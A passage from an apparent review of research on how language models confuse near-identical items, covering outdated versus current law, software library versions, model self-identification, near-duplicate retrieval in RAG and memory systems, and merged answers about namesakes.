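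The researchers tested the hints only on old-law cases, so a hint that pushed a model towards old law in every case would also have looked successful. Gains on old-law cases can come with more errors on new-law cases. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, used medium reasoning effort instead of none, its score rose from 0.124 to 0.410 on old-law cases but fell from 0.788 to 0.682 on new-law cases.

### Why the error can go either way

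In the German questions about recent amendments, models applied law that was too old, whereas in the Chinese cases they mostly applied law that was too new. A model cannot recall an amendment made after its training data ended, so it falls back on the earlier text. The Chinese Civil Code, by contrast, had been in force for years when the tested models were trained, so they could recall both the Code and the earlier statutes and had to choose between them.

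Overshadowing might explain that choice if the Code appeared more often in the training text. But neither study counted mentions, and the old Contract Law had been in force since 1999, so judgments and commentary on it had two decades to accumulate. Another possible explanation is that models treat legal questions as being about current law unless something suggests otherwise. The short reminder supports this explanation because it improved the answers without adding legal facts.

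A question that requires the older version of a law can reveal a preference for newer law, but not a preference for older law. Prior and colleagues used different models for their two kinds of question, so their results do not show whether any one model prefers older or newer law. Huang and colleagues tested the same models on both kinds of case, so they have stronger evidence of which version the models prefer.

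### When a prompt names the software version

A new version of a software library, a collection of code that other programs can call, may rename a function or change its parameters, the settings that a call passes to it. For example, in *GitChameleon 2.0*, Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 of Seaborn, a plotting library. The model used the parameter "bw" from an earlier version, although version 0.13.0 required "bw_method" and "bw_adjust" instead.

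The benchmark has 328 such problems, all based on documented changes that break older code. Most of the versions were released before the models' training data ended, so the models had probably seen them. The largest commercial models of the time solved only 48% to 51% of the problems. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects, and it lowered the score of OpenAI's o1 from 51% to 41%. Showing the models the error message from a failed test helped much more, raising GPT-4.1 mini's score from 44% to 68%. Code that calls the wrong version often produces such an error, but a wrong answer about a law does not.

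Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, isolated the effect of naming the version. They tracked more than 16,000 functions and similar items across 29 versions of the Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, and recorded which items a version had added, removed or altered. Thirteen models filled in a missing call in real code. Describing the missing function without naming it raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. Also naming the library version brought no measurable improvement.

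The models did this without extended reasoning. The researchers then repeated the PyTorch test on three models with extended reasoning turned on. Naming the version raised accuracy on evolving functions by 1.7 to 2.8 points, compared with a change of −0.1 to 1.6 points without reasoning.

This finding covers only whether the model chose the right function name. Even on evolving functions, at most 2.5% of the answers named a function from a different version, so stating the version could correct few errors of this kind. Most wrong answers were real functions that did not fit the task or functions that had never existed. Models confused versions more often when they had to write out a function's full list of parameters from memory. About 4% to 14% of the parameters they gave for functions that had changed belonged to another version. Those prompts always named the version, so the study shows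 that this confusion persists when the version is stated, but not how much worse it would be otherwise.

Models did worst on recent versions. With PyTorch, GPT-5.1 scored 7.5 points lower on evolving items than on stable ones for the oldest version, and 24.8 points lower for the newest. Outdated training data can't fully explain this. The training data of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 extended past the release of every version in the test, but the gap still grew towards the newest versions for all three, and their scores on stable items did not fall. Cipollone and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much code using each version existed when the models were trained, which resembles the effect of popularity on people with the same name.

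The ranking uses the harmonic mean of each model's scores on stable and evolving items, just as F1 uses the harmonic mean of purity and inverse purity. A model with 90 on stable items and 60 on evolving ones gets 72 instead of the average of 75, so a high score on stable items cannot fully offset a low score on evolving ones. The final score also subtracts half the variation in the evolving score between versions and half the rate of errors in which the answer belongs to another version. GPT-5.4 came first with 86.0, followed by GPT-5.5 with 85.1, and the smallest Qwen3.5 model came last with 52.6.

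The models also gave little sign of detecting the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a web search tool but never used it for any of the 16,444 prompts that named the PyTorch version.

### Which version a model picks by default

If nobody specifies a version, the model has to choose one. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and asked them to note the version of each library they used. The median version each model chose had come out 9 to 31 months before that model's training data ended. For GPT-5.4, the lag was about 16 months.

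Different models often chose the same versions. Across the ten models, 75% of the version numbers given for Requests, a library for fetching web pages, were 2.31.0, although more than 50 versions exist. Wang and colleagues suggest that training favours versions that were well established by the data's cutoff date, because a version needs time to accumulate mentions in documentation and project files. They did not measure those mentions directly.

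About 11% of the version numbers matched no published release, and most of these followed the library's usual numbering style. One was 4.8.0 for the image library opencv-python, whose actual releases have four-part numbers such as 4.8.0.74. These numbers are fabrications, though close to real ones. Choosing an old but real version is not fabrication, and it may not be conflation either, since the code may work well with that version.

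Many of the versions the models chose could not be installed together or did not work with Python 3.12. Many also had known security flaws, and telling the models to avoid such versions reduced the share of libraries with flaws by at most 2.2 percentage points. Supplying version numbers the researchers had checked cut that share from 33–46% to 10–22%. In a separate set of tasks, it also raised the share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs that installed and passed an automatic check from 36% to 92%. Adding descriptions of the chosen version's functions made little further difference.

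Supplying a version number helped here because most of the failures came from the choice of version, and the number removed that choice. Naming a version did not help in *LibEvoBench*, where the version was already fixed and the model had to remember what it contained.

The reported range of 9 to 31 months is uncertain because the developers of six of the ten models, including those at both ends of the range, had not published a cutoff date. The researchers asked those six models for their cutoff dates instead. GPT-5.4's lag of 16 months is more reliable because its cutoff comes from its developer.

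### Models that misstate which model they are

Models are also unreliable about their own names. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that 7 of 27 models misidentified themselves or their origins. They also collected earlier reports, including cases where GPT-4 identified itself as GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and where Google's Gemini Pro, when asked in Chinese, identified itself as a Baidu model.

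To test whether such models were copies of the ones they named, Li and colleagues compared the models' outputs. The outputs differed considerably, and they concluded that the false claims were hallucinations. A model has no information about its own name unless training or the prompt supplies it. Most of its training text predates its release, so that text can contain much more about earlier models than about the model itself. This would explain why GPT-4 gave the name of a predecessor.

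A more recent study, Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, put 16 models under deliberate pressure. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that hid questions about the model's name, developer or country inside stories, puzzles or images. If a model evaded the question, another model asked up to three increasingly direct follow-up questions. A judge model then decided whether the answer was correct, directly wrong, indirectly wrong (for example, a guess or an answer in a role) or missing. The main measure was

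strict rate = directly wrong answers / all conversations

The strict rate was 82% for MiniMax-M2.5, 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus and 66% for Step-3.5-Flash, but close to zero for GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast. It also fell sharply between successive versions, from 61% for Kimi-K2.5 to 11% for Kimi-K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest that the later versions had more training on their identity, but they did not test this. The rates measure how well models resist misleading prompts, and a user who simply asks a model for its name would probably see fewer errors.

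A model that misstates its own name does not necessarily confuse other models with one another. Developers can teach a model one fixed answer about itself, and the company that runs a chatbot can put the model's name in the instructions that precede every conversation. Neither measure helps a model determine whether a price or a test score belongs to version 4.1 or 4.1 Pro. The large drop in self-naming errors between Kimi-K2.5 and Kimi-K2.6 is therefore no evidence that the later model is better at distinguishing other companies' releases.

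The two identity studies do not test that ability. The software results are a closer comparison, because library versions also share a name and differ in small details. These results suggest that models will be least reliable about the newest AI releases, even those that came out before the models' training data ended, because less had been written about them by then.

### Executive orders and bills

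The German and Chinese studies do not include executive orders or successive drafts of a bill, so any conclusion about these is an inference. The inference is strongest for questions about past events. If a user asks which executive order covered reports of AI safety tests in March 2024, the correct answer is Order 14110, which was in force at the time. A model that treats the question as one about current policy may answer with Order 14179, much as the models in the Chinese study applied the Civil Code to earlier disputes. A similar reminder helped considerably with Chinese law, so stating the date and asking the model to check which order was in force then is an easy precaution.

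The error could be less likely with executive orders than with statutes because each order has its own number, while an amended section of a statute usually keeps the old one. A question about an order can therefore contain a clearer clue. But the error could also be more likely because orders do not match up provision by provision, as the Civil Code and the earlier statutes often do. Order 14179 has no new version of the reporting requirement in Order 14110, and a third order, 14148, revoked Order 14110. A correct answer depends on how the three orders relate to one another as well as what each one contains.

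Both studies used only texts that had been law at some point, so their evidence applies less directly to bills. The RAISE Act never became law in the form the legislature passed in June 2025. A search tool that keeps only the text in force on a given date would discard that version. This is right for a company that wants to know its obligations, but a journalist who wants to know what the legislature passed needs the discarded text. A tool for bills therefore needs to record each text's legislative stage as well as its date.

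The evidence also does not predict which version of the RAISE Act a model would favour. The software studies suggest it could be the June 2025 version, which had more time to accumulate coverage, while the Chinese study suggests the version that became law.

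## Search tools that fetch the wrong near-duplicate

A search tool can give a model text it never learned or cannot recall. But when several documents have almost the same wording, the tool may return the wrong one, and the model then bases its answer on a real text that does not apply.

### Where near-duplicates collide

A RAG system splits each document into passages in advance and stores an embedding of each one. When a user asks a question, the system finds the k passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's and gives them to the model. Near-duplicates can cause problems at each step.

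Splitting a document into passages removes the context that distinguishes it from others. A bill's title and date usually appear on its first page, while the clause on penalties may come twenty pages later. Once separated, that clause may contain nothing that identifies the bill or version it came from.

Embedding then gives near-duplicate passages nearly the same list of numbers. De Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, a conceptual paper without measurements, gives an example from Article 6 of Brazil's constitution, which lists social rights. Amendments added housing in 2000, food in 2010 and transport in 2015. If a user asks whether the constitution included a right to housing in 1999, the correct answer is no. The successive versions share most of their words, so similarity gives the search no sound basis for choosing the 1999 text. It may even favour the current text,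 which contains the word "housing", while the 1999 text is the right evidence because it lacks the word. (This last point is an inference from how similarity search works.)

Search becomes harder as the collection grows. Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *When More Documents Hurt RAG*, studied a chatbot at the Wyoming Department of Transportation. They kept the same 32 questions and the 16 documents that answered them, and added other documents at random. As the collection grew from 54 to 1,128 documents, the share of the top ten passages that came from the right documents fell from 76% to 28%. A collection full of near-duplicates could be harder still, since the added documents were not chosen for their resemblance to the right ones.

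Finally, the system may return passages from several versions at once. In *VersionRAG*, Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025) asked about the status of a function in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript code. A standard search returned passages from versions 14.21.3, 15.14.0 and 16.20.2, which described the function's status differently. The model still had to work out which passage answered the question.

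### Contracts that differ mainly in the parties

Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, measured how often a search goes to the wrong document. Their measure, Document-Level Retrieval Mismatch (DRM), is the share of retrieved passages that come from a document other than the one containing the answer:

DRM = passages from wrong documents / all retrieved passages

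If a search returns eight passages and six come from other contracts, DRM is 6/8, or 75%.

The researchers tested a standard pipeline on several kinds of legal document. On a set of 362 non-disclosure agreements, DRM was over 95%. These agreements consist largely of stock clauses and differ in a few details, such as the parties and dates. One question asked whether Evelozcity's agreement lets the recipient independently develop similar information. The top result was the heading of another company's agreement. The clause that answers the question does not name Evelozcity, so the name in the question could not lead the search to it.

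To fix this, they had GPT-4o mini summarise each document in about 150 characters and put the summary at the start of every passage from that document before embedding it. The summary for the Evelozcity agreement named the company, and the search now returned the right clause first. Across the benchmark, which also covered merger agreements, general contracts and privacy policies, the summaries roughly halved DRM. The remaining mismatch was highest for non-disclosure agreements and privacy policies.

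More specific summaries did not help further. Two legal experts helped write instructions for summaries that stressed how agreements differ, such as in subject, duration and exceptions. With these summaries, the search found the Evelozcity agreement but returned its opening boilerplate, which did not answer the question. Reuter and colleagues suggest that a dense summary may outweigh the passage's own content. Adding keyword search had a similar drawback. At its heaviest weighting, it lowered average DRM from 19.3% to 18.2%, but the share of relevant text found also fell, from 41.8% to 36.6%.

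A low DRM therefore does not guarantee a useful passage. A high DRM can also be partly unavoidable, because the researchers retrieved up to 64 passages at a time. If an agreement has only 20 passages, even a perfect search that returns 64 must take 44 from other documents, which gives a DRM of 69%. DRM is most useful for comparing systems that return the same number of passages. The study tested only the search step, so it does not show how many wrong answers the mismatches would cause.

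### French tax law and the date of the question

Different versions of a law are harder to tell apart than different contracts, because even the title may be the same. For *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) built a benchmark, FiscalQA Pro, to test whether dated versions solve this problem. They collected 32,436 versions of articles from France's tax codes, an average of four per article. One article, on tax-exempt income, has 94 versions.

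Article 219 of the General Tax Code, for example, sets the standard rate of corporate income tax, which was 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020 and 26.5% in 2021, and has been 25% since 2022. Suppose a user asks for the standard rate for a fiscal year that began on 1 January 2018. In the researchers' example, a model answering from memory gives 25%. A model with a search tool that holds only current law also gives 25%, but can cite a genuine article for it. On a taxable profit of €1 million, the error would understate the tax by about €83,000.

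A versioned system stores a start and an end date with each text. Once it has found Article 219, it selects the version for which

start date ≤ date in the question < end date

For 1 January 2018, this condition selects the version with the 33⅓% rate. The embeddings help find the article but are not used to choose between its versions.

Cymbler and colleagues tested eleven models on 209 questions about 33 articles. A program, rather than a model judge, marked an answer correct only if it gave both the right article and the exact figure.

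| What the model received | Average correct | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3.0% | 0–12.0% |
| The right article in its current version | 2.7% | 0.5–10.5% |
| Five articles found by search, each in the version for the question's date | 98.3% | 95.2–99.5% |
| The right article in the right version | 99.1% | 94.7–100% |

The low scores in the first two rows partly result from how the questions were selected. The researchers asked the models every candidate question four times without documents and dropped any that a model answered with the right figure. This removed well-known rates, and Article 219 itself is not in the scored set. They also dropped questions whose answer still appeared in the current text. For 208 of the 209 remaining questions, current law does not contain the answer, so a model that relies on it will fail. The 3.0% and 2.7% therefore do not estimate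 how often models get French tax law wrong in ordinary use.

The last two rows show that the questions were answerable, since models of very different sizes read the figure correctly almost every time they had the right version. The full search did almost as well as giving the models the correct text. It missed the right version for only two questions, both about the same article.

However, the questions helped the search by including details that users may not provide. All 209 gave a date, and 175 gave the article's number. Two of the three authors work at Talia, the company behind the search system, so they were partly evaluating their own technology. They published the models' answers, so others can check the scoring, but nobody outside Talia can rerun the search because the company has not released the system.

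The experiment also lacks a search over all versions that ignores their dates, a comparison that matters for conflation. The current-law system held only the new version, so it could not confuse it with an old one. FiscalQA Pro thus shows how leaving out old versions hurts performance, but not how often similarity search picks the wrong version when all of them are included.

Huwiler and colleagues tested that case with software documentation, using an index that contained many versions of the same pages. With standard search, the model DeepSeek-R1 70B correctly answered 11 of 20 questions about a specific version (55%). The researchers' own system, which restricted the search to the version named in the question, answered all 20 correctly. The test was small, and the researchers built both the benchmark and their system.

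### Scientific papers with the same name

A search can also return the wrong item when unrelated items share a name. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need*, examined 144,523 papers in AI and related fields with titles that begin with a short name and a colon. They found that 19.5% shared their name with at least one other paper. In total, 148 papers used the name "PRISM", on subjects from pathology to AI safety.

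The researchers chose 1,400 papers with shared names and 1,400 with unique names, matched by year, subject category and title length. Each query combined a paper's name with three words taken from its abstract by a fixed rule. A keyword search over titles ranked the right paper first for 85.1% of the unique names and 59.4% of the shared ones.

Much of this gap depends on how much text is indexed. With an embedding search over titles, the gap was 15.3 percentage points. When the index also contained the abstracts, it fell to 6.9 points, with 94.8% for unique names and 87.9% for shared ones. The abstracts suited this test especially well because the three clue words came from them. Someone who only vaguely remembers a paper may choose less helpful words.

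Clues work best when the papers with the same name are about different things. The words "cytoplasmic", "perinuclear" and "lymphoblastic" were enough to pick out a paper on cell images from the 148 called PRISM. The two papers called AutoInit are harder to separate because both are about how to set a neural network's initial weights. Given the name and the words "exploding", "initialization" and "vanishing", which fit the goal of both papers, the title searches picked the wrong one. Among names shared by exactly two papers, an embedding search picked the right paper 85.9% of the time when the topics differed and 61.0% when they were the same, compared with 50% for guessing.

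### People with the same name in an assistant's memory

Some assistants keep a memory store of facts from earlier conversations and add the relevant ones to the model's input. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, checked what such a store supplies before the model writes anything. If a user is writing to a colleague called Alex about the time of a meeting, the store may supply the old time, or the time of a meeting with a different Alex.

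In 145 of 1,200 simulated requests (12.1%), the input contained a fact about the wrong person. All 145 were among the 223 requests in which a name was ambiguous, so almost two thirds of those requests were affected. In 94 cases, the search ranked the right fact first but filled the remaining places with facts about the other person, so a test that checks only the top result would miss these cases.

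The store must also detect when a new message replaces an old fact. A false split treats one meeting as two, so both the old and the new time stay in use. A false merge treats two meetings as one, so the new message removes a time that is still correct. This error is harder to notice because the correct fact is absent. When the researchers made the store miss 20% of the links between old and new facts, 37% of inputs contained an outdated value. When they introduced false merges at the same rate, 22.5% of requests lost their current value.

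The four language models did worse than a simple rule at this task, although they recognised at least 98% of the updates and the rule recognised 80.7%. The models sometimes filed a fact under the wrong property of the right person, such as a room under a meeting time, and so removed facts that were still correct. With the rule, 78.1% of inputs contained the current fact and no outdated facts or facts about the wrong person, compared with 56.0% to 64.4% with the models.

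Retrieving only facts about the person the user is writing to removed every wrong-person error in the main test, but the store then found only 2.0% of the facts that users needed about anyone else. A more flexible method scored each possible person by their connection to the conversation and how recently they had come up. It cut wrong-person errors from 12.1% to 3.2% and still found 98.5% of the facts needed about other people.

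Neither method worked well on LoCoMo, a public set of long conversations in which three different speakers are called John. For questions about speakers who shared a first name, 54.3% of inputs contained a fact from a namesake's conversation, and the strict filter reduced this only to 30.1%. The scoring method could not help because the store had recorded every John as "john", leaving only one candidate to score. A store needs a separate identifier for each person from the start, because later ranking cannot separate people the store has already merged.

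### Filtering by identifier and date

The most direct remedy is to exclude the wrong documents before the similarity search begins. For versions of a law, this requires a stable identifier for the law and dates in both the database and the question. For software, a version number can replace the dates. FiscalQA Pro and VersionRAG show that this can work well when the information is available, although date filtering was less reliable in the German statute study.

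A filter fails if the question lacks the necessary detail or the system misreads it. In VersionRAG, the model that sorted questions by type and extracted details such as the version number was 92% accurate. Some questions also need more than one version. To find out when Node.js removed a function, a system has to compare versions, which it can't do if the filter leaves only one. VersionRAG therefore stores the changes between versions as separate entries. On ten questions about changes that no changelog recorded, it answered six correctly, while the alternatives each answered at most one.

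A search system that stores only one date for each law may select the wrong text. De Martim distinguishes the date when officials record a law, the date when it enters into force and the date from which it applies to events. These can differ, for example when a law is retroactive. Amending laws also often state only the new wording, so the complete text in force on a given day may not exist as a document until someone assembles it from the original law and its amendments.

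Strict filters are risky when the system is unsure where to look. Subedi and colleagues compared searches over a whole collection with searches limited to one category of document. On a collection of nine public sources, choosing a single category lowered the share of correct answers from 78.2% to 56.4%, because a wrong choice excluded the evidence. A softer version searched both the most likely categories and the whole collection, then merged the ranked results. It raised the share to 82.7% and did not significantly reduce correctness on any collection.

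Those categories separated different kinds of document, so soft filtering may not have the same advantage with versions of one text. Searching the whole collection as well protects against a wrong choice, but it also lets the superseded version back into the results. A strict filter is probably better when the question states an exact version or date. If the system has to guess, it could search more widely and label every passage with its version.

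### Rules for version and scope

Two rules may be in force on the same day but apply to different cities or people. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2027), in *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents*, describe DeepKnown, a commercial system for Chinese government rules and similar documents. When it takes in a document, it records the issuer, document number, dates and type, and which documents replace one another. It also records the places, periods and groups of people the document covers. The system then applies explicit rules to exclude documents that do not apply, and ranks the rest.

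This approach requires much more metadata than a date filter, and a mistake in that metadata can remove the right document. DeepKnown therefore excludes documents only when its confidence in the extracted metadata is high enough, and otherwise uses the metadata to adjust the ranking. If too little evidence remains, it relaxes the filters one at a time. People also review the extracted metadata, which is ongoing work.

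The developers compared DeepKnown with Gemini File Search, Google's hosted retrieval service, on 200 questions over about 73,000 documents. DeepKnown scored 97.7 out of 100 and Gemini File Search scored 88.1. The result is weak evidence for the rules because the developers evaluated their own product and the two systems also used different models, indexes and answer formats. Eight of Gemini File Search's answers automatically scored zero because they were empty or had no citation, which accounts for up to 4 points of the 9.6-point gap.

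Seven other Google answers cited documents but were substantively wrong. One gave 80,000 yuan as a Shenzhen district's allowance for people with doctorates, but the rule set it at 200,000. The smaller figure could belong to another district, an older rule or another group of applicants, but the study did not trace the error.

### Putting the document's identity into each passage

The summaries that Reuter and colleagues added are the easiest of these remedies to apply, since they need no existing metadata and only one model call per document. Other studies add known details instead. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), adding information about the source paper to each passage greatly improved a search over about 281 scientific papers. Without that information, a question could identify the right paper, but the passages' embeddings had nothing to match it with. *Utilizing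 Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise found that adding details such as the filing year and form type to the start of each passage improved retrieval.

Some of these gains may come from adding text, whatever its content. Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026) point out in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* that any text placed before a passage changes its embedding. They controlled for this by adding real headings from unrelated documents as a placebo. Reuter and colleagues had no such control, so their results do not show how much of the improvement came from the content of the summaries.

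Added text also affects how a search ranks results but doesn't exclude any of them. A short summary of the RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 could be almost identical to a summary of the amended version, so adding the summaries might not separate the two. Adding the date and legislative stage would help more, but a similarity search could still rank the wrong version first.

Keeping such labels current also takes a lot of work. If every passage of Order 14110 began with "in force", the system would have to rewrite and re-embed them all when the order was revoked. Wang and colleagues chose separate metadata fields partly for this reason. With those fields, when a new document arrives, the system only has to update the record of what replaced what.

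### Searching for orders and bills

None of these studies tested executive orders or successive drafts of a bill, but their results suggest that a search tool for orders would need to store each order's number as a separate field. A keyword search for "14110" is less reliable because it can also return orders 14179 and 14148, which both mention that number.

Many users will not know the order's number. "Trump's AI order" fits both 14179 and 14365, and adding "national AI policy" may not distinguish them, just as the shared research goal did not distinguish the two AutoInit papers. The signing date, or a detail found in only one of the orders, would be a better clue.

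Before a search tool can filter sources on the RAISE Act by version, a person or program has to read each one and record which version it describes. The publication date is not enough, because an article from 2026 may recount what the legislature passed in June 2025. A filter that keeps only articles from 2026 could therefore still return the $10 million penalty from the earlier version, and a filter that drops older articles could remove an accurate account of the vote.

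## Merging documents the model has in front of it

A model can mix up two similar items even when its search tool has found the right documents about both. Suppose a user asks about the maximum penalties under New York's RAISE Act, and the model receives two accurate articles. One describes the bill the legislature passed in June 2025, and the other describes the version the governor signed that December. The model has to distinguish the two versions and match each penalty to the right one.

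### How a model ties a fact to a name

Researchers use the term binding for the way a model connects items that belong together in a prompt, such as a version of a bill and its penalty. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied binding with lists of simple statements, such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". They found that models combine three mechanisms to answer questions about such a list:

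- The positional mechanism relies on order. To answer "Who loves pie?", the model works out that "pie" is in the second statement and retrieves the person in that statement.
- The lexical mechanism relies on the word in the question. To answer "What does Ann love?", the model finds the statement that contains "Ann" and retrieves the food in it.
- The reflexive mechanism relies on a pointer to the answer itself. Information moves only forward through a text, so the word "Ann" cannot hold information about "pie", which comes later. To answer "Who loves pie?", the model can use "pie" to obtain a pointer to "Ann" and then follow it.

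To tell the mechanisms apart, the researchers ran a model on two prompts and copied its representation of the last token from the source prompt into the receiving prompt. In the source prompt, Ann came second and loved pie, and the question asked what Ann loves. The receiving prompt paired Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea. If the model answered "jam", it was using position, because jam was second in the receiving prompt. "Ale" meant it was looking for Ann's name, and "pie" meant it was following a pointer to the answer.

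In lists of 20 statements, position largely determined the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and many of the other answers came from nearby statements. The researchers combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of the answer in statement i:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex × [i = l] + w_ref × [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the statements that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select, and each w is a weight. N is a bell curve centred on p, and is widest when p is in the middle of the list. A bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The positional mechanism therefore also supports neighbouring answers, while the other two support one answer each. The formula's predictions had a similarity of about 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the actual probabilities of a small Gemma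 model. A version that used only exact position scored 0.44. The mixture of mechanisms appeared in all nine models tested, which had 2 to 72 billion parameters.

All the names in these experiments were distinct, so what happens with shared names is an inference:

- If two articles both write "the RAISE Act", the name in the question matches both, and the lexical mechanism has no basis for choosing between them.
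- A blurred positional signal can spill over into the next passage, which in a set of search results may well concern a near-duplicate. Long documents could make this worse. When the researchers put filler text between the statements, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal became less precise.
- The reflexive mechanism could fail if two possible answers share a token. Some tokenizers begin both 14141 and 14179 with "141", so a pointer to that token could lead to either order.

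Some sentences also require a model to represent facts about two entities at a single word. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that models often failed on these sentences but did much better when the same facts came in an order that avoided the overlap. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently, so this weakness may be fading in the strongest models.

### Where knowledge can conflict

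A 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues, which *MillStone* (2025) summarises, sorts knowledge conflicts into three types. A model's memory can conflict with a document, as when it has learned that a maximum penalty is $10 million and reads that it is $1 million. Two documents can conflict with each other. A model's memory can also be inconsistent, so that different questions get conflicting answers, as when Llama-2 7B gave different founding dates for the "Red Crescent" and the "Red Crescent Society".

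*MillStone* also summarises results from ConflictBank, a collection of 533,000 claims with supporting evidence. Models readily accepted outside evidence, but favoured evidence that agreed with their memory. Plausible claims close to a model's existing knowledge caused more confusion than obvious errors. Facts about a near-duplicate are usually plausible in this way because they have the right form and subject area.

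A model's internal state contains some sign of whether a document conflicts with the model's memory. *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio, 2025) reproduced an earlier experiment in which a simple classifier used the middle layers of LLaMA-3-8B to detect such conflicts with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But the patterns for conflicts did not account for hallucinations in general. Detecting that two figures differ also doesn't show whether they describe the same thing.

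*Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) suggests that conflicts within a prompt may be easier to handle than conflicts within a model's memory, because models can identify contradictions in text they are given. However, models do not always act on these contradictions. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites one study in which searches returned contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions, even though the questions were clear, and another in which leading models often ignored such conflicts and answered with too much confidence.

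### Real and apparent conflicts

Two documents may disagree about one thing, or they may only seem to disagree because they describe two things. To tell which, it helps to split each statement into a subject, a version, an attribute and a value:

- RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, maximum first penalty, $10 million
- RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, maximum first penalty, $1 million

A conflict is real if the subject, version and attribute all match and the values cannot both be true. Here the versions differ, so the conflict is only apparent. A model that fails to distinguish the versions will treat them as one law with two maximum penalties and may try to choose the correct one. The table illustrates this with invented answers.

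| How the model settles the disagreement | Possible answer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| It trusts the newer article | The legislature passed the Act in June with a $1 million maximum | The June version gets the December figure |
| It trusts the figure that more articles give | The governor signed a $10 million maximum | The December version gets the June figure |
| It combines the figures | The maximum is between $1 million and $10 million | The answer fits neither version |
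| It rejects one figure as a mistake | Early reports wrongly gave $10 million | The answer discredits an accurate article |

Each of these rules can be sensible when the documents really conflict. Trusting the newer article, for example, gives a user who asks about current law the right figure. Conflation occurs when the model applies that figure to the bill as it stood in June.

Executive orders can cause the same mistake. An article from 2023 may report that "the AI executive order" requires companies to share safety test results, while one from 2025 reports that "the AI executive order" removes barriers to American leadership. A model that assumes both articles describe the same order could write that Trump amended it to drop the reporting requirement. Order 14148 revoked the 2023 order, Order 14110, and the 2025 article describes a separate order, Order 14179.

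A model can also make the opposite mistake, a false split. For example, if two articles describe the signed version and one contains a typing error, the model might invent another version to explain the difference. The number and kind of differences can help distinguish an error from a separate version. Articles that differ in penalty, date and legislative stage probably describe two versions, whereas if they agree on everything except one figure, one of them probably contains a mistake.

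Some researchers build this distinction into their tests. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) reprints a prompt by Cattan and colleagues that asks a model to classify disagreements between search results. One of its categories, complementary information, covers vague questions for which several answers can be correct. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides 5,781 examples in a similar way. The model should find the one correct answer when documents contain misinformation, faulty reasoning or facts from different times. It should report all the valid answers when the documents differ in perspective or level of detail, or describe different entities with the same name.

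### Documents about namesakes

The namesake examples come from an earlier test, *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024). The researchers generated its 36,098 questions using Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list people, places and works that share a name. Each question came with passages about at least two namesakes that gave different answers. The researchers checked 100 examples by hand and found problems in about 6% of them.

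One question asked in which state "Judge Day" was born. The passages gave Alabama for Charles Bernard Day, Rhode Island for Edward William Day and Ohio for William Louis Day. A complete answer has to include all three names and states. Lee and colleagues distinguished four kinds of incomplete answer:

| Kind of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Partial | William Louis Day was born in Ohio and Edward William Day in Rhode Island |
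| Ambiguous | Ohio was Judge Day's birthplace |
| Merged | Judge Day's birthplaces were Alabama, Ohio and Rhode Island |
| No answer | The passages do not say |

They considered merged answers the most problematic. In one, Llama 2 7B combined Joseph R. Grundy and Felix Grundy into a single "Senator Grundy" who served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. The same failure can produce whole biographies that mix details of people who share a name.

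The next table shows how often each kind of answer occurred when the models received only relevant passages and no worked examples.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Ambiguous | Merged | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 38.9% | 25.0% | 12.0% | 21.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.8% | 41.9% | 4.4% | 18.9% | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.9% | 32.1% | 15.2% | 21.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 12.9% | 33.7% | 22.7% | 23.0% | 7.7% |
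| GPT-3.5 | 7.0% | 47.4% | 18.9% | 20.2% | 6.5% |

The models could read the individual passages. With just one relevant passage, they recovered an average of 77% to 86% of the words in the correct answer, compared with 39% to 63% when they had to cover all the namesakes. The prompt also put the title of the Wikipedia article before each passage, which gave the models the information they needed to tell the namesakes apart.

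Most of the failed answers left out names rather than swapping facts. The automatic scoring would have accepted an answer that gave each judge the other's birthplace, but Lee and colleagues found no such swap in the 600 answers they inspected. The merged category is also fairly broad, because it includes answers that named one person but gave another's fact without a name. Even so, leaving out the names is enough to cause conflation, because a reader told that Judge Day was born in three states cannot work out which birthplace belongs to which judge.

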